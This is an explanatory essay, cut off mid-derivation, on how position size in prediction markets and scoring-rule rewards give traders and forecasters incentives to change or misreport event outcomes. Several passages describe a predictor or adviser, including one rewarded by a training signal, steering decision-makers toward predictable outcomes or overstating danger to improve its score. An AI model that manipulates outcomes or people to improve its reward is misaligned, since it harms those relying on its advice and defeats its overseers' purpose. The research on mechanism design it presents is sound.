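# How position size sets a trader's incentive to influence the outcome of an event

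## Forecasts, event contracts and two ways of being paid by an outcome

Anyone who earns money from the outcome of an event has a reason to change that outcome. Two common arrangements tie a reward to a future event. In the first, a forecaster states a probability and is later graded for accuracy, and in the second, a trader buys contracts that pay out if the event happens. Both reward good judgment about the future, but they give quite different incentives to someone who can also affect the event.

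*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) uses the question of whether a new factory will open by the end of the quarter, which can illustrate both forecasts and event contracts. Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo! and Google had by then begun running small internal markets on questions about their own business. Suppose two employees of the firm building the factory each think there is a 70% chance it will open on time. One is a forecaster and reports that figure to management, which will grade it. The other is a trader and buys contracts. Either might be able to speed up or delay the work, which is why Ottaviani and Sørensen chose a company as their setting.

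### How an event contract works

An event contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Neither the US Commodity Exchange Act nor the regulations under it define the term. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, has nonetheless used it since at least 2008, according to its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Exchanges that list such contracts are called prediction markets. The two largest are Kalshi, a US exchange supervised by the CFTC, and Polymarket, whose main platform runs on a public blockchain outside CFTC supervision. Polymarket opened a regulated US arm in late 2025.

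A bookmaker sets its own odds, whereas prices on a prediction market come from traders' offers to buy and sell. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a "yes" contract priced at 40 cents, which represents a 40% chance. Traders who think the event is more likely than that expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is less likely expect to profit by taking the other side. The price only approximates the probability, however. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap contracts pay off substantially less often than their prices imply (cited in Macey and Enriques, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, 2026).

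Contracts are created in pairs. Under the rules that Ottaviani and Sørensen borrow from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a trader can pay $1 at any time for one contract that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one of the two will pay out, so their prices must add up to $1. If "yes" costs 40 cents, "no" costs 60. The number of pairs is unlimited, because the dollar paid for each pair covers its payout. But every "yes" contract has a matching "no" contract, so a trader who wants a large position on one side needs other people willing to hold the other.

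The trader at the factory buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents each, for $400. She can sell them at the market price before the quarter ends, after which she has no further stake in whether the factory opens. If she holds them to the end, she receives $1,000 if the factory opens, a profit of $600, and otherwise loses her $400.

Settlement is the step in which a person or a piece of software establishes what happened and the contract pays accordingly. For the factory, someone has to rule on what counts as open, and a ribbon-cutting in a half-finished hall could lead to a dispute. Other contracts leave no room for a ruling. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. Code on the blockchain makes the payment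 automatically, using a price from an oracle, an outside service that combines data from many exchanges into one figure. Both kinds of contract pay according to what is reported, which can differ from what happened.

Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2.0 billion in July 2025 to $53.0 billion in July 2026, when sports made up about four fifths of the total, and then fell to $47 billion in August. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that the US midterm elections accounted for $2.7 billion across some 34,000 election-related markets, many of which saw very little trading.

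### How a Brier score works

The forecaster buys nothing. He tells management "70%", and at the end of the quarter management compares the figure with what happened, counting 1 if the factory opened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and that 1 or 0, and lower is better. The name comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts. (His original version added up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles every figure for a question with two answers.)

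The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the factory opens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. One who is certain and wrong scores 1, the worst possible score. Graders average the score over many questions because one outcome is weak evidence of skill.

Squaring the error has a purpose. Write q for the probability that the forecaster really believes and p for the one that he states. The score that he expects is

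q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

His choice of p affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so he expects to do best by stating exactly what he believes. If he believes the probability is 70%, he expects a score of 0.21 if he says 70% and a worse score of 0.25 if he says 90%. A grading rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The rule encourages honest reporting, but the calculation assumes that the forecaster cannot affect q, so it does not cover a forecaster who can make the factory open.

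A score becomes a reward only when somebody ties it to a consequence, such as a bonus, a place in a ranking or, for an AI system, a training signal. Suppose the firm pays the forecaster $100 minus $100 times his score. He receives $91 if the factory opens and $51 if it does not.

### The stake in the outcome and the outlay

A person's stake in the outcome is the difference between what they receive if the event happens and what they receive if it does not. The forecaster's stake is $91 − $51, or $40, and the trader's is $1,000.

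Her outlay, the money that she paid for the position, was $400, and it is easy to mistake that for the amount she has riding on the factory. But the $400 is gone in both cases. It affects whether the purchase was a good idea, and it has no bearing on how much better off she will be if the factory opens than if it does not. The algebra in Ottaviani and Sørensen makes the point in general. Let w be a trader's starting wealth, p the price of a "yes" contract and x the number of "yes" contracts she holds beyond any "no" contracts. Leaving aside the cost of any action she takes, her wealth at the end is

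- w + (1 − p)x if the event happens,
- w − px if it does not.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels w and p and leaves x, which is $1 for every contract in the net position. For a stake of a given size, the price determines only how much she must pay.

So the two quantities can lie far apart, in either direction. A trader who buys 1,000 "yes" contracts and 1,000 "no" contracts has laid out $1,000 and has no stake at all. In the other direction, low prices buy large stakes. At 90 cents a contract, each dollar of outlay brings a stake of $1.11. At 40 cents it brings $2.50. Macey and Enriques report bets on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by January 31, 2026, at an average price of about 7.4 cents: an outlay of $38,533 returned a profit of $485,346. The contracts therefore paid out about $524,000, and that was the stake, more than thirteen times the money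 at risk. (Macey and Enriques discuss the trades as a matter of inside knowledge. The figures are useful here only for their proportions.)

On Kalshi, an observer can tell from a trader's outlay the most that the trader can lose on the contracts. The exchange requires traders to cover their whole potential loss in advance, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, a summary of a Fortune report.

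A trader's stake also includes what she stands to gain or lose outside the contracts. If her boss has promised her a $1,000 bonus for an on-time opening, her total stake is $2,000. If she instead bought 1,000 "no" contracts to insure against losing that bonus, her stake is zero because the two offset each other. Companies also use event contracts as insurance. UA.News mentions a recycling firm that offset its exposure to cardboard prices with Kalshi contracts in November 2026, and a broker who arranged Kalshi trades of $25,000 to $7 million without always knowing the clients' other exposures. This makes the market harder to police, because an exchange can count a trader's contracts but may not know what else she stands to gain or lose from the event.

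### Three kinds of manipulation

Economists usually sort market manipulation into information-based, trade-based and action-based kinds, a division that goes back to Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*.

Information-based manipulation means spreading falsehoods to move a price. A trader who holds "yes" contracts on the factory might circulate an invented memo about early completion, wait for the price to rise, and sell. Macey and Enriques think ordinary fraud law can handle such cases.

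Trade-based manipulation uses buying and selling itself to mislead. Allen and Gale showed that someone with no information can profit just by trading shares, without spreading false information, as long as other investors think the trader might know something. This is harder on a prediction market. Macey and Enriques point out that the manipulator has to buy at prices she believes are wrong, and that the contract will end at $0 or $1 however the price moved in between. Unless she can sell to someone she has fooled, she can expect to lose money when the price is corrected. Fake trading is still common on these markets for other reasons, such as platform rewards for active accounts. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that about a quarter of the leading platform's historical volume came from traders dealing with themselves, which is a reason to treat volume figures with some caution.

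Action-based manipulation means doing something that changes what an asset is really worth. In the stock market, for example, a trader could bet against a company's shares and then burn down its warehouse. Allen and Gale note in *Stock Price Manipulation*, the working-paper version of their article, that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 addressed one obvious route by making it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short, which means taking a position that gains when the price falls. Outsiders rarely have the means to damage a large public company, and Macey and Enriques call the practice virtually unheard of in securities markets.

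They do not think that prediction markets have the same protection, because so many event contracts concern small things that one person controls, such as whether a referee calls a foul or a chief executive says a particular word on an earnings call. Contracts on the unemployment rate or the path of a hurricane are different because a trader with a huge position may have a strong reason to want a result but no way to bring it about.

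The relation between position size and outcomes belongs to this third kind. Ottaviani and Sørensen also place their subject here, and they distinguish it from attempts to move a contract's price to sway decision-makers who watch that price. This third kind takes two forms. Outcome influence changes whether the event happens, as when the trader works through the weekend to get the factory open or deliberately misplaces a safety certificate to keep it shut. Settlement manipulation changes the reading, price or ruling that determines the contract's payout, without changing the event itself, as when the trader persuades the person who rules on the contract that the ribbon-cutting counted as an opening.

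Settlement manipulation does not fit the three-way division perfectly. In the scheme that Dai and colleagues study, a trader holds a contract on Bitcoin's price and then buys or sells Bitcoin itself moments before the close. This is a trade in the Bitcoin market, so it could be classed as trade-based manipulation. For the event contract, it resembles an action because it changes the fact on which the contract pays. It seems better to group it with outcome influence, because the usual remedy for a false price fails here. Other traders cannot correct the price by betting against it until the truth comes out, since the contract settles on the altered price. Macey and Enriques do much the same when they list, among the people who can control a contract's result, an employee who picks the source that resolves a disputed contract.

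An insider trader profits from knowing what will happen, and the event would have gone the same way without the trade. Insider trading can be hard to distinguish from manipulation of the outcome using trading records alone, because a large, well-timed bet on an unlikely event could be either.

Both employees at the factory now want it to open on time, which would be worth $40 to one and $1,000 to the other. Suppose each could raise the chance of an on-time opening from 70% to 90% by making some effort or taking some risk. How much would each gain from this, and who decides how large that gain can be?

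## What a Brier-scored forecaster gains by changing an outcome

Raising the chance of an on-time opening from 70% to 90% earns the forecaster at the factory an expected $8 if he has already told management "70%" and cannot revise it, or $12 if he does the work first and then reports 90%.

### Acting after the report

Let r be the probability that he has reported. Turning a "no" into a "yes" improves his Brier score by

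r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1.

The forecaster's stake in the outcome is 2r − 1 points of score, where r is the probability he reported. At r = 0.7 the stake is 0.4 points, or $40 at the firm's rate of $100 per point. An action that only shifts the odds earns him a fraction of that stake on average. Raising the true probability from p to p' raises his expected score by (p' − p)(2r − 1), so moving it from 70% to 90% adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, or $8.

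| Reported probability r | Score if "no" | Score if "yes" | Gain from turning "no" into "yes" | Gain at $100 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.80 | −$80 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.40 | −$40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.40 | $40 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | $80 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | $100 |

The gain is at most 1, and only a forecaster who claimed certainty can reach that. One who said 50% gains nothing from changing the outcome. Forecasters who said less than 50% gain by preventing the event, so one who said 10% gains by keeping the factory shut. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo et al., 2014) mentions a worker who deliberately delays a project to make her prediction about it come true.

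The largest gains in the table go to confident forecasters who learn that they are about to be wrong. A forecaster who honestly says 99% expects the factory to open anyway, so he has little reason to arrange it. Suppose that, just after an honest report of r, he could guarantee the opening. The guarantee would change the outcome with probability 1 − r and gain him 2r − 1 when it did, so its expected value is (1 − r)(2r − 1). That peaks at 0.125, or $12.50, when r is 75%. But if he has reported 99% and learns in the final week that an inspector is about to refuse the safety certificate, getting the certificate through is worth $98 to him.

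### Acting before the report

An honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of p(1 − p). If he first moves the probability to p' and then reports p', he expects p'(1 − p'). Acting therefore saves him

p(1 − p) − p'(1 − p').

Raising the event's probability from 70% to 90% lowers the forecaster's expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p), by 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12, or $12 at $100 per point. The saving cannot exceed 1/4, because p(1 − p) is always between 0 and 1/4. The forecaster saves the full 1/4 by turning an even chance into a certainty.

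| True probability before | True probability after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

This forecaster gains from making the outcome more certain, whether or not the factory opens. Cutting the chance of an opening from 70% to 10% improves his expected score as much as raising it to 90%. If he finds it easier to lose a safety certificate than to hurry a building crew, he has a reason to lose the certificate. Lowering the chance only to 50% would hurt him, though, because the outcome would be harder to predict than it was at 70%. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the same preference in an adviser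 whose only influence is its advice. If the adviser's reward depends on predictive accuracy, it has a reason to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results.

The extra $4 for acting before the report follows from the general theory of proper scoring rules, which *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) explains geometrically. If a forecaster's report is fixed, his expected score is a straight line in the true probability. If he reports honestly at every probability, it is a curve that touches each line where that line's report is true and is better than the line everywhere else. A forecaster who can update his report moves along the curve instead of the line. Under the Brier score, if his original report was honest, this improves his expected score by (p' − p)², which is 0.04 here.

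The forecaster can report before he finishes the work, as long as his forecast takes the work into account. He could say 90% on Monday, work through the weekend and still expect a score of 0.09. Saying 90% also gives him more reason to do the work. His stake, the difference between his score if the event happens and his score if it doesn't, is now 0.8 instead of 0.4, and if he skipped the weekend's work, his forecast would be too high because the event would have only a 70% chance.

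Oka and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who forecast their own actions under strictly proper rules, which give the highest expected score only to an honest report. If a person chooses the declaration that maximizes what she expects to receive, she will later have no reason to depart from it. Their example is a worker who photographs a site either by day or at night. On a cloudy day she values both equally, so she plans to toss a coin, and she declares an 80% chance of working by day overall. Under the scoring rule, that declaration pays her 4.85 for a daytime photograph and 1.21 for a night one. When a cloudy day comes, she therefore works by day instead of tossing the coin. On a rainy day she values night work 8 units more than day work, so she works at night despite the extra 3.64 for working by day. The reward makes her more predictable only when her own preferences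 are weaker than the reward.

### How far the cap holds

The firm that scores the forecaster also decides how much a point is worth. It chose $100, so the forecaster can never gain more than $100 by acting after his report, or expect to gain more than $25 by acting before it. He cannot raise these limits by being more confident or ambitious. Paying $1 million per point would create a serious temptation, but that would be the firm's choice, whereas a trader chooses for himself how many contracts to hold.

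A small gain may also not be worth the effort of acting. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who choose each week how hard to work on a shared project and also bet on its success. The market pays by a quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score. When hard work has a drawback or benefit of its own, within a certain range, both employees work exactly as hard as they would without the market and report honestly. When it has no such drawback or benefit, they may slack off and misreport, because even a small gain is then worth having. The model is stylized, with two rounds of trading, extended to four, and each employee assumes that the other does not think ahead. Still, it suggests why a modest score might do little harm in an ordinary office.

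The cap of 1 belongs to the Brier score and not to proper scoring rules in general. The logarithmic score, another widely used proper rule, grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability that he gave to whatever actually happened. Once he has reported r, turning a "no" into a "yes" improves his score by ln(r/(1 − r)), which has no upper limit:

- At r = 0.7 the gain is 0.85.
- At r = 0.99 it is 4.6.
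- At r = 0.999999 it is 13.8, and at r = 1 it is infinite.

A forecaster who gave an event a 99.9999% chance and then sees it becoming unlikely would go to far greater lengths to make it happen under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, where he can never lose more than one point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logarithmic score is also used outside forecasting contests. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

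A forecaster who acts before he reports has much less to gain under the logarithmic score than one who acts afterwards. On a yes-or-no question, he can expect to gain at most ln 2, about 0.69, again by turning an even chance into a certainty. Gains are unlimited only after a confident report has started to go wrong, which seldom happens to a forecaster whose confidence is justified. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a version in which the operator multiplies the logarithm by a constant it chooses. A smaller constant reduces every stake and gain in proportion, but the stake still grows without limit as reports approach certainty.

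Even under the Brier score, one action can settle many questions. Suppose that management asks 30 questions that all depend on the factory, such as whether the first delivery will leave by a certain date, and the forecaster answers 90% to each. If the missing certificate would turn every answer to "no", producing it saves him 0.8 points on each question, or $2,400 in total. Averaging the scores does not reduce this incentive when all the answers depend on the same action. Management still controls the total at stake, because it decides how many questions to ask. If forecasters could propose their own questions, they would control part of their exposure, much as a trader does.

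A tournament weakens the cap in another way, because a tiny difference in score can decide a large prize. For example, in a contest of 50 questions with $10,000 for the best average, the leader has 0.180 and the runner-up 0.185. The runner-up said 70% on a question that is heading for "no", and the leader said 50%. Changing that outcome to "yes" improves the runner-up's average by 0.4/50, or 0.008, and leaves the leader's unchanged. The runner-up then wins the $10,000, whereas the same change would have earned him $40 at the factory's rate.

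Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, encouraged entrants to distort their probabilities by paying the top few places. According to research by Krause (2021) and others on forecasting competitions, when only the best score wins, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. Extreme reports also raise a forecaster's stake in the outcome. An entrant who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 95% has a stake of 0.9 instead of 0.4.

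Competition can reverse which outcome a forecaster wants. If he is judged only by his lead over a rival who reported s, his stake is (2r − 1) − (2s − 1), or 2(r − s). Someone who said 60% against a rival's 90% is better off if the factory stays shut, although he predicted that it would probably open. Hudson proposes such competition as a remedy for the adviser's preference for predictable actions, since a more predictable world helps every competitor equally and so gives none of them a lead. The remedy works only if the forecasters cannot act themselves. A reader commenting on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* objected that predictors who could influence the world would still want to make their own forecasts come true at their opponents' expense.

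### Scoring rules that never reward harm

A cap limits the reward for sabotage without removing it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, asked whether a scoring rule could remove that reward. In their model, a principal pays for forecasts and prefers some outcomes to others. One or more agents report their probabilities and can then act to change the odds. The principal sees only the outcome and pays accordingly. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never gives an agent a reason to do something that makes the principal worse off. They warn that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage an attack, and that a company's market on a product release might encourage sabotage.

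Some proper scoring rules never reward an agent for shifting the odds in a way that leaves the principal worse off. For a yes-or-no question, a rule has this property if and only if, whatever the agent reports, it pays him at least as much when the principal's preferred outcome happens as when it does not. With three or more outcomes, and no limit on what the agent can do, his payments for any given report must rise linearly with the principal's utility. Otherwise he could profit from some shift in the odds that harmed the principal.

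The Brier score fails this test in the factory example, because it pays anyone who reports less than 50% more if the opening is late. The firm can fix this by adding $100 to the forecaster's payment whenever the factory opens on time. The bonus does not depend on his report, so he still does best by reporting honestly. His stake was $100 × (2r − 1) and is now $200r, which is never negative. He also no longer benefits from sabotage before he reports, since his expected payment for an honest report becomes $100 + $100p², which rises with the chance of an on-time opening. At a 70% chance, the bonus raises the firm's expected payment to him from $79 to $149.

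Shi and colleagues show that a principal-aligned mechanism for n agents can, in the worst case, cost on the order of n times as much as one that is not principal-aligned. Chen and Pennock describe a cheap mechanism that is not principal-aligned, the market scoring rule. Participants take turns revising a shared forecast. Each one receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the old one, so most of the payments cancel and the operator pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. Under the Brier score at $100 per point, starting from 50%, the operator pays at most $25, however many people take part.

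A participant who changes the forecast from s to r has a stake of 2(r − s), as in the contest against a single rival, so everyone who lowers the forecast gains if the factory fails to open. Building the $100 bonus into the rule does not help, because each participant would receive it with the new score and pay it out with the old one. The firm has to pay for a separate incentive for every participant, which may be affordable with a handful of employees but would be very expensive in a public market with thousands of traders.

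Cutting every payment would save money but also weaken the incentive to forecast well. Shi, Conitzer and Guo's erratum (2009) defines a rule as providing incentive c if, for every fixed answer an agent might give without thinking, there is some belief under which honest reporting would pay at least c more. For the Brier score c is 1/4, because the safest thoughtless answer is 50%, which scores a quarter of a point less than an honest report when the outcome is certain. A quarter of a point is also the most a forecaster can expect to gain by influencing the outcome before he reports. If the firm cuts its rate from $100 to $10 per point, both amounts fall from $25 to $2.50.

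A published forecast can also move the event by itself, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers rush to withdraw their money. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and Oesterheld and colleagues give a more general analysis. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after its publication has had its effect. Suppose a forecast of 60% would be a fixed point, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the true chance. Publishing 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the true chance only to 80%, but improves the expected score to 0.20, so the forecaster does better by overstating the danger. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some situations like this, and that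 under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. For two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can build a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule then has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes no rule can do this, and the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows with the forecast's influence.

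## What a trader gains by changing an outcome

The trader at the factory holds 1,000 "yes" contracts, so raising the chance of an on-time opening from 70% to 90% earns her an expected $200. The same action earns the forecaster $8 if he has already reported 70%. If she held 100,000 contracts, it would earn her $20,000, but the forecaster would still gain $8.

The trader's stake in the outcome is $1 per contract, whatever she paid. If she holds n "yes" contracts, an action that raises the event's probability by d raises her expected payout by d × n dollars. Someone who holds n "no" contracts gains the same amount by lowering the probability by d. The forecaster's gain is also d times a stake, but only the trader chooses the size of her stake.

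### How many contracts a dollar buys

Spending K dollars at a price of q dollars per contract buys K/q contracts, so $1,000 buys a stake of $2,000 at 50 cents and $50,000 at 2 cents. Prices are lower for events that traders consider less likely, so a dollar buys the largest stake in the events they consider least likely.

A trader can get the same terms by betting against a near-certainty. When "yes" costs 98 cents, "no" costs 2 cents. This case may be more worrying, because it is often easier to stop an expected event than to cause an unexpected one.

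Leverage multiplies the stake further. A trader who controls a position worth L times her own money can use K dollars to buy LK/q contracts at a price of q. With $400 of her own, fivefold leverage and a price of 40 cents, she holds 5,000 contracts instead of 1,000.

### When an action pays for itself

Suppose that the trader is risk-neutral, which means that she cares only about her average winnings and not about how widely they vary. The event has probability π if she does nothing, so she expects her contracts to pay πn. If she spends c on an action that raises the probability by d, she expects (π + d)n − c. The action pays when dn is greater than c, or

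n > c/d.

This threshold includes neither the starting probability nor the price of the contracts. The cost c includes everything she gives up by acting: money, effort and the risk of punishment. For example, a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine adds $5,000 to c.

If each contract pays $1 when the event happens, a trader who can spend $5,000 to raise its probability by 40 percentage points needs 5,000/0.4, or 12,500, contracts to break even on average. A trader with 10,000 contracts would lose $1,000 on average by acting, and a trader with 50,000 would gain $15,000. Buying 12,500 contracts costs $6,250 at 50 cents each and $250 at 2 cents each, if enough people are willing to sell at that price.

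A forecaster who reported 90% and receives $100 per Brier point would gain only $32 from the same action, so he would not spend $5,000 on it. The action would be worthwhile only if the firm paid him more than $15,625 per point.

The threshold applies to each trader separately, so it matters whether one side of the market is concentrated. Because contracts come in pairs, the two sides always have equal stakes in total. But if one trader holds 12,500 "yes" contracts and 125 others hold 100 "no" contracts each, an action that raised the probability of "yes" by 40 percentage points would be worth $5,000 to her. Preventing it would be worth only $40 to each of the others, so none of them has much reason to spend money on stopping her.

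### Leverage when contracts must be fully paid for

Traders who must pay for their contracts in full can still use leverage by borrowing the money elsewhere. Suppose the trader adds a $1,600 loan to her own $400 and buys 5,000 contracts at 40 cents. If she has to repay the loan whatever happens, her stake is $5,000, because the repayment and the purchase price are the same whether or not the factory opens. If she could leave the loan unpaid after losing, she would end with $3,400 if the factory opened and nothing if it did not, ignoring interest. Her stake would fall to $3,400 because the lender would bear part of the loss, but it would still be 8.5 times her own money.

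Margin trading builds this kind of credit into the exchange by letting the trader deposit only part of what she could lose. Kalshi did not yet offer it on event contracts in late November 2026, when UA.News still listed the full-collateral requirement among the constraints on the exchange's growth. Kalshi had spent much of the year preparing to offer it, and in March an affiliate obtained a licence to operate as a futures commission merchant, a type of broker that holds customers' collateral. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) noted that Kalshi still needed CFTC approval to change its rulebooks.

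Kalshi asked for that approval on September 22. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that the request excluded contracts on sports, culture and "mentions", which pay if someone says a particular word. According to CoinGape's *Kalshi Seeks CFTC Approval to Offer Margin Trading on Event Contracts*, the filing covers "economic, financial, political, commercial, and other objectively verifiable events", and only traders who meet certain capital requirements could take part. The New Republic's *Kalshi Begs Trump Administration for Even More Power*, citing CNBC, adds that margin would apply to contracts with distant expiry dates and would cost more as expiry approached.

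These exclusions cover many of the events that one person can decide alone, but not all. A factory opening would presumably count as a commercial event, and the people who work there can affect it.

Polymarket also applied to offer leveraged trading in the United States, as Haberler's *Polymarket kaldıraçlı işlemlere hazırlanıyor* (2026) reported in July. The CFTC, by contrast, proposed in December to limit retail customers who deal directly with a clearing house to fully collateralised trades, which might also stop them from using credit cards as collateral, according to UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*. The CFTC gave the public 60 days to comment on the proposal, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026).

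A trader can also build a stake in the event through other instruments. Suppose shares in the company that owns the factory cost $50, and would rise to $53 if the factory opened on time and fall to $48 if it did not. Each share carries a stake of $5, the difference between those two prices. An option to buy a share at $50 would be worth $3 if the factory opened on time and nothing otherwise, the same as three "yes" contracts. If "yes" costs 40 cents, the option should cost about $1.20.

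| What $1,000 of the trader's own money buys | Quantity | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at $50 | 20 | $100 |
| Shares at $50 with 4.9 times leverage | 98 | $490 |
| Options at $1.20 to buy a share at $50 | 833 | $2,500 |
| Event contracts at 40 cents | 2,500 | $2,500 |
| Event contracts at 40 cents with 5 times leverage | 12,500 | $12,500 |
| Event contracts at 2 cents | 50,000 | $50,000 |

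The leverage of 4.9 comes from a real product. In November 2026, Kalshi began listing perpetual futures, which track a price and have no expiry date, on the shares of Qualcomm, McDonald's, Amgen and Costco (An0n, *U.S. regulators clear crypto-style stock futures for the first time*). Polymarket had launched perpetual futures with up to 20 times leverage for international traders in September, covering assets including stocks, indices and commodities (CoinGape, *Polymarket Launches Perpetual Futures Trading With Up to 20x Leverage*, 2026).

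Shares give a small stake per dollar because most of a company's value does not depend on one factory. But large companies' shares trade in quantities that few event contracts could absorb, so a trader can take a larger position in them. The last row of the table also suggests that margin rules matter less than they might seem. A fully paid contract at 2 cents carries four times the stake per dollar of a contract at 40 cents with fivefold leverage. A lender also usually closes a leveraged position if losses use up the deposit, so the trader could lose her stake before she had time to influence the outcome.

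Linked contracts can also give a trader a large stake. A parlay pays only if several events all happen. Suppose one combines the factory's opening, at 40 cents, with three unrelated events that each have an even chance. It should cost 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 dollars, or 5 cents, so a trader can buy 20,000 of them for $1,000. At first, they give her no more reason to influence the opening than $1,000 of ordinary contracts at 40 cents would. Raising the chance of an opening by 20 points raises the chance that the parlay pays by only 2.5 points, so she gains $500 either way. But if the other three events happen first, she has a $20,000 stake in the factory's opening, for which she paid $1,000.

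Parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion of volume in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

### How hard a trader pushes

The threshold c/d suits an action that someone either takes or does not take. Many actions come in degrees, like extra hours on a building site, and then even a small position gives some reason to act. Suppose that raising the probability by d costs $31,250 × d², so that 40 points again cost $5,000. A trader with n contracts does best by choosing d = n/62,500:

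- With 1,000 contracts she adds 1.6 points and gains $8 after costs.
- With 12,500 she adds 20 points and gains $1,250.
- With 25,000 she adds 40 points and gains $5,000.

Doubling the position doubles the push and quadruples the net gain.

Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a market in which every trader can influence the outcome. Their traders are members of a company who bet on whether a project will finish on time. Each has an initial opinion and some private information, and chooses a position and a level of effort, m. Positive effort helps the project and negative effort harms it. The cost of effort, c(m), rises more and more steeply as effort increases in either direction, and is the same for helping the project as for harming it by the same amount.

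Effort can be measured by its effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale, an effort of 1.35 raises a 70% chance to 90% but a 2% chance only to about 7%.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, all the traders know that the others can influence the outcome, and the price reflects the combined effect. The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen concede may be unrealistic, in order to keep influence over the outcome separate from influence over the price.

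A trader increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If she is risk-neutral, believes the event has probability π and holds a net position of n "yes" contracts, this happens when

c′(m) = π(1 − π) × n.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, π(1 − π) is how much that effort raises the probability, and n is her stake. This is the comparison of c with dn, applied to each small increase in effort.

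The traders in the paper are risk-averse, so what matters to them is the gap in utility, the value they place on their wealth, between winning and losing. Let w₁ be a trader's wealth if the event happens, w₀ her wealth if it does not, u her utility and q the price of a "yes" contract. If she has also chosen the position that suits her beliefs at that price, the condition becomes

c′(m) = (1 − q)π × [u(w₁) − u(w₀)] / u′(w₀),

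where u′(w₀) is the value to her of an extra dollar after a loss. Everything on the right is positive except possibly the term in square brackets, which is positive only if she is better off when the event happens. That gives their Proposition 1: a trader helps the project if and only if she holds more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts. Traders who bet against the project try to make it fail.

The log-odds scale makes cheap contracts less of an incentive to influence the outcome. If prices match the true chances, an effort of 1.35 is worth about $2,650 to someone with $1,000 of contracts at 2 cents, and about $286 to someone with the same amount at 70 cents. The 2-cent contracts would pay out 35 times as much, but the gain from the effort is only about nine times as large, because the same effort adds fewer percentage points to the probability of the less likely event. Ottaviani and Sørensen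 present this scale as one of many possible choices, and it does not suit every event. For example, an executive who can say a particular word on an earnings call can raise the probability of its being said to 100% as easily from 2% as from 50%.

### Why opposing efforts do not cancel out

Since optimists push one way and pessimists the other, their efforts might be expected to cancel. Proposition 3 shows that they generally do not. It considers two traders who are equally risk-averse and disagree about the project. Ottaviani and Sørensen give them a utility function under which their attitude to a gamble does not depend on their wealth. With A as the measure of risk aversion, the condition for effort then simplifies to

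c′(m) = (π − q)/A.

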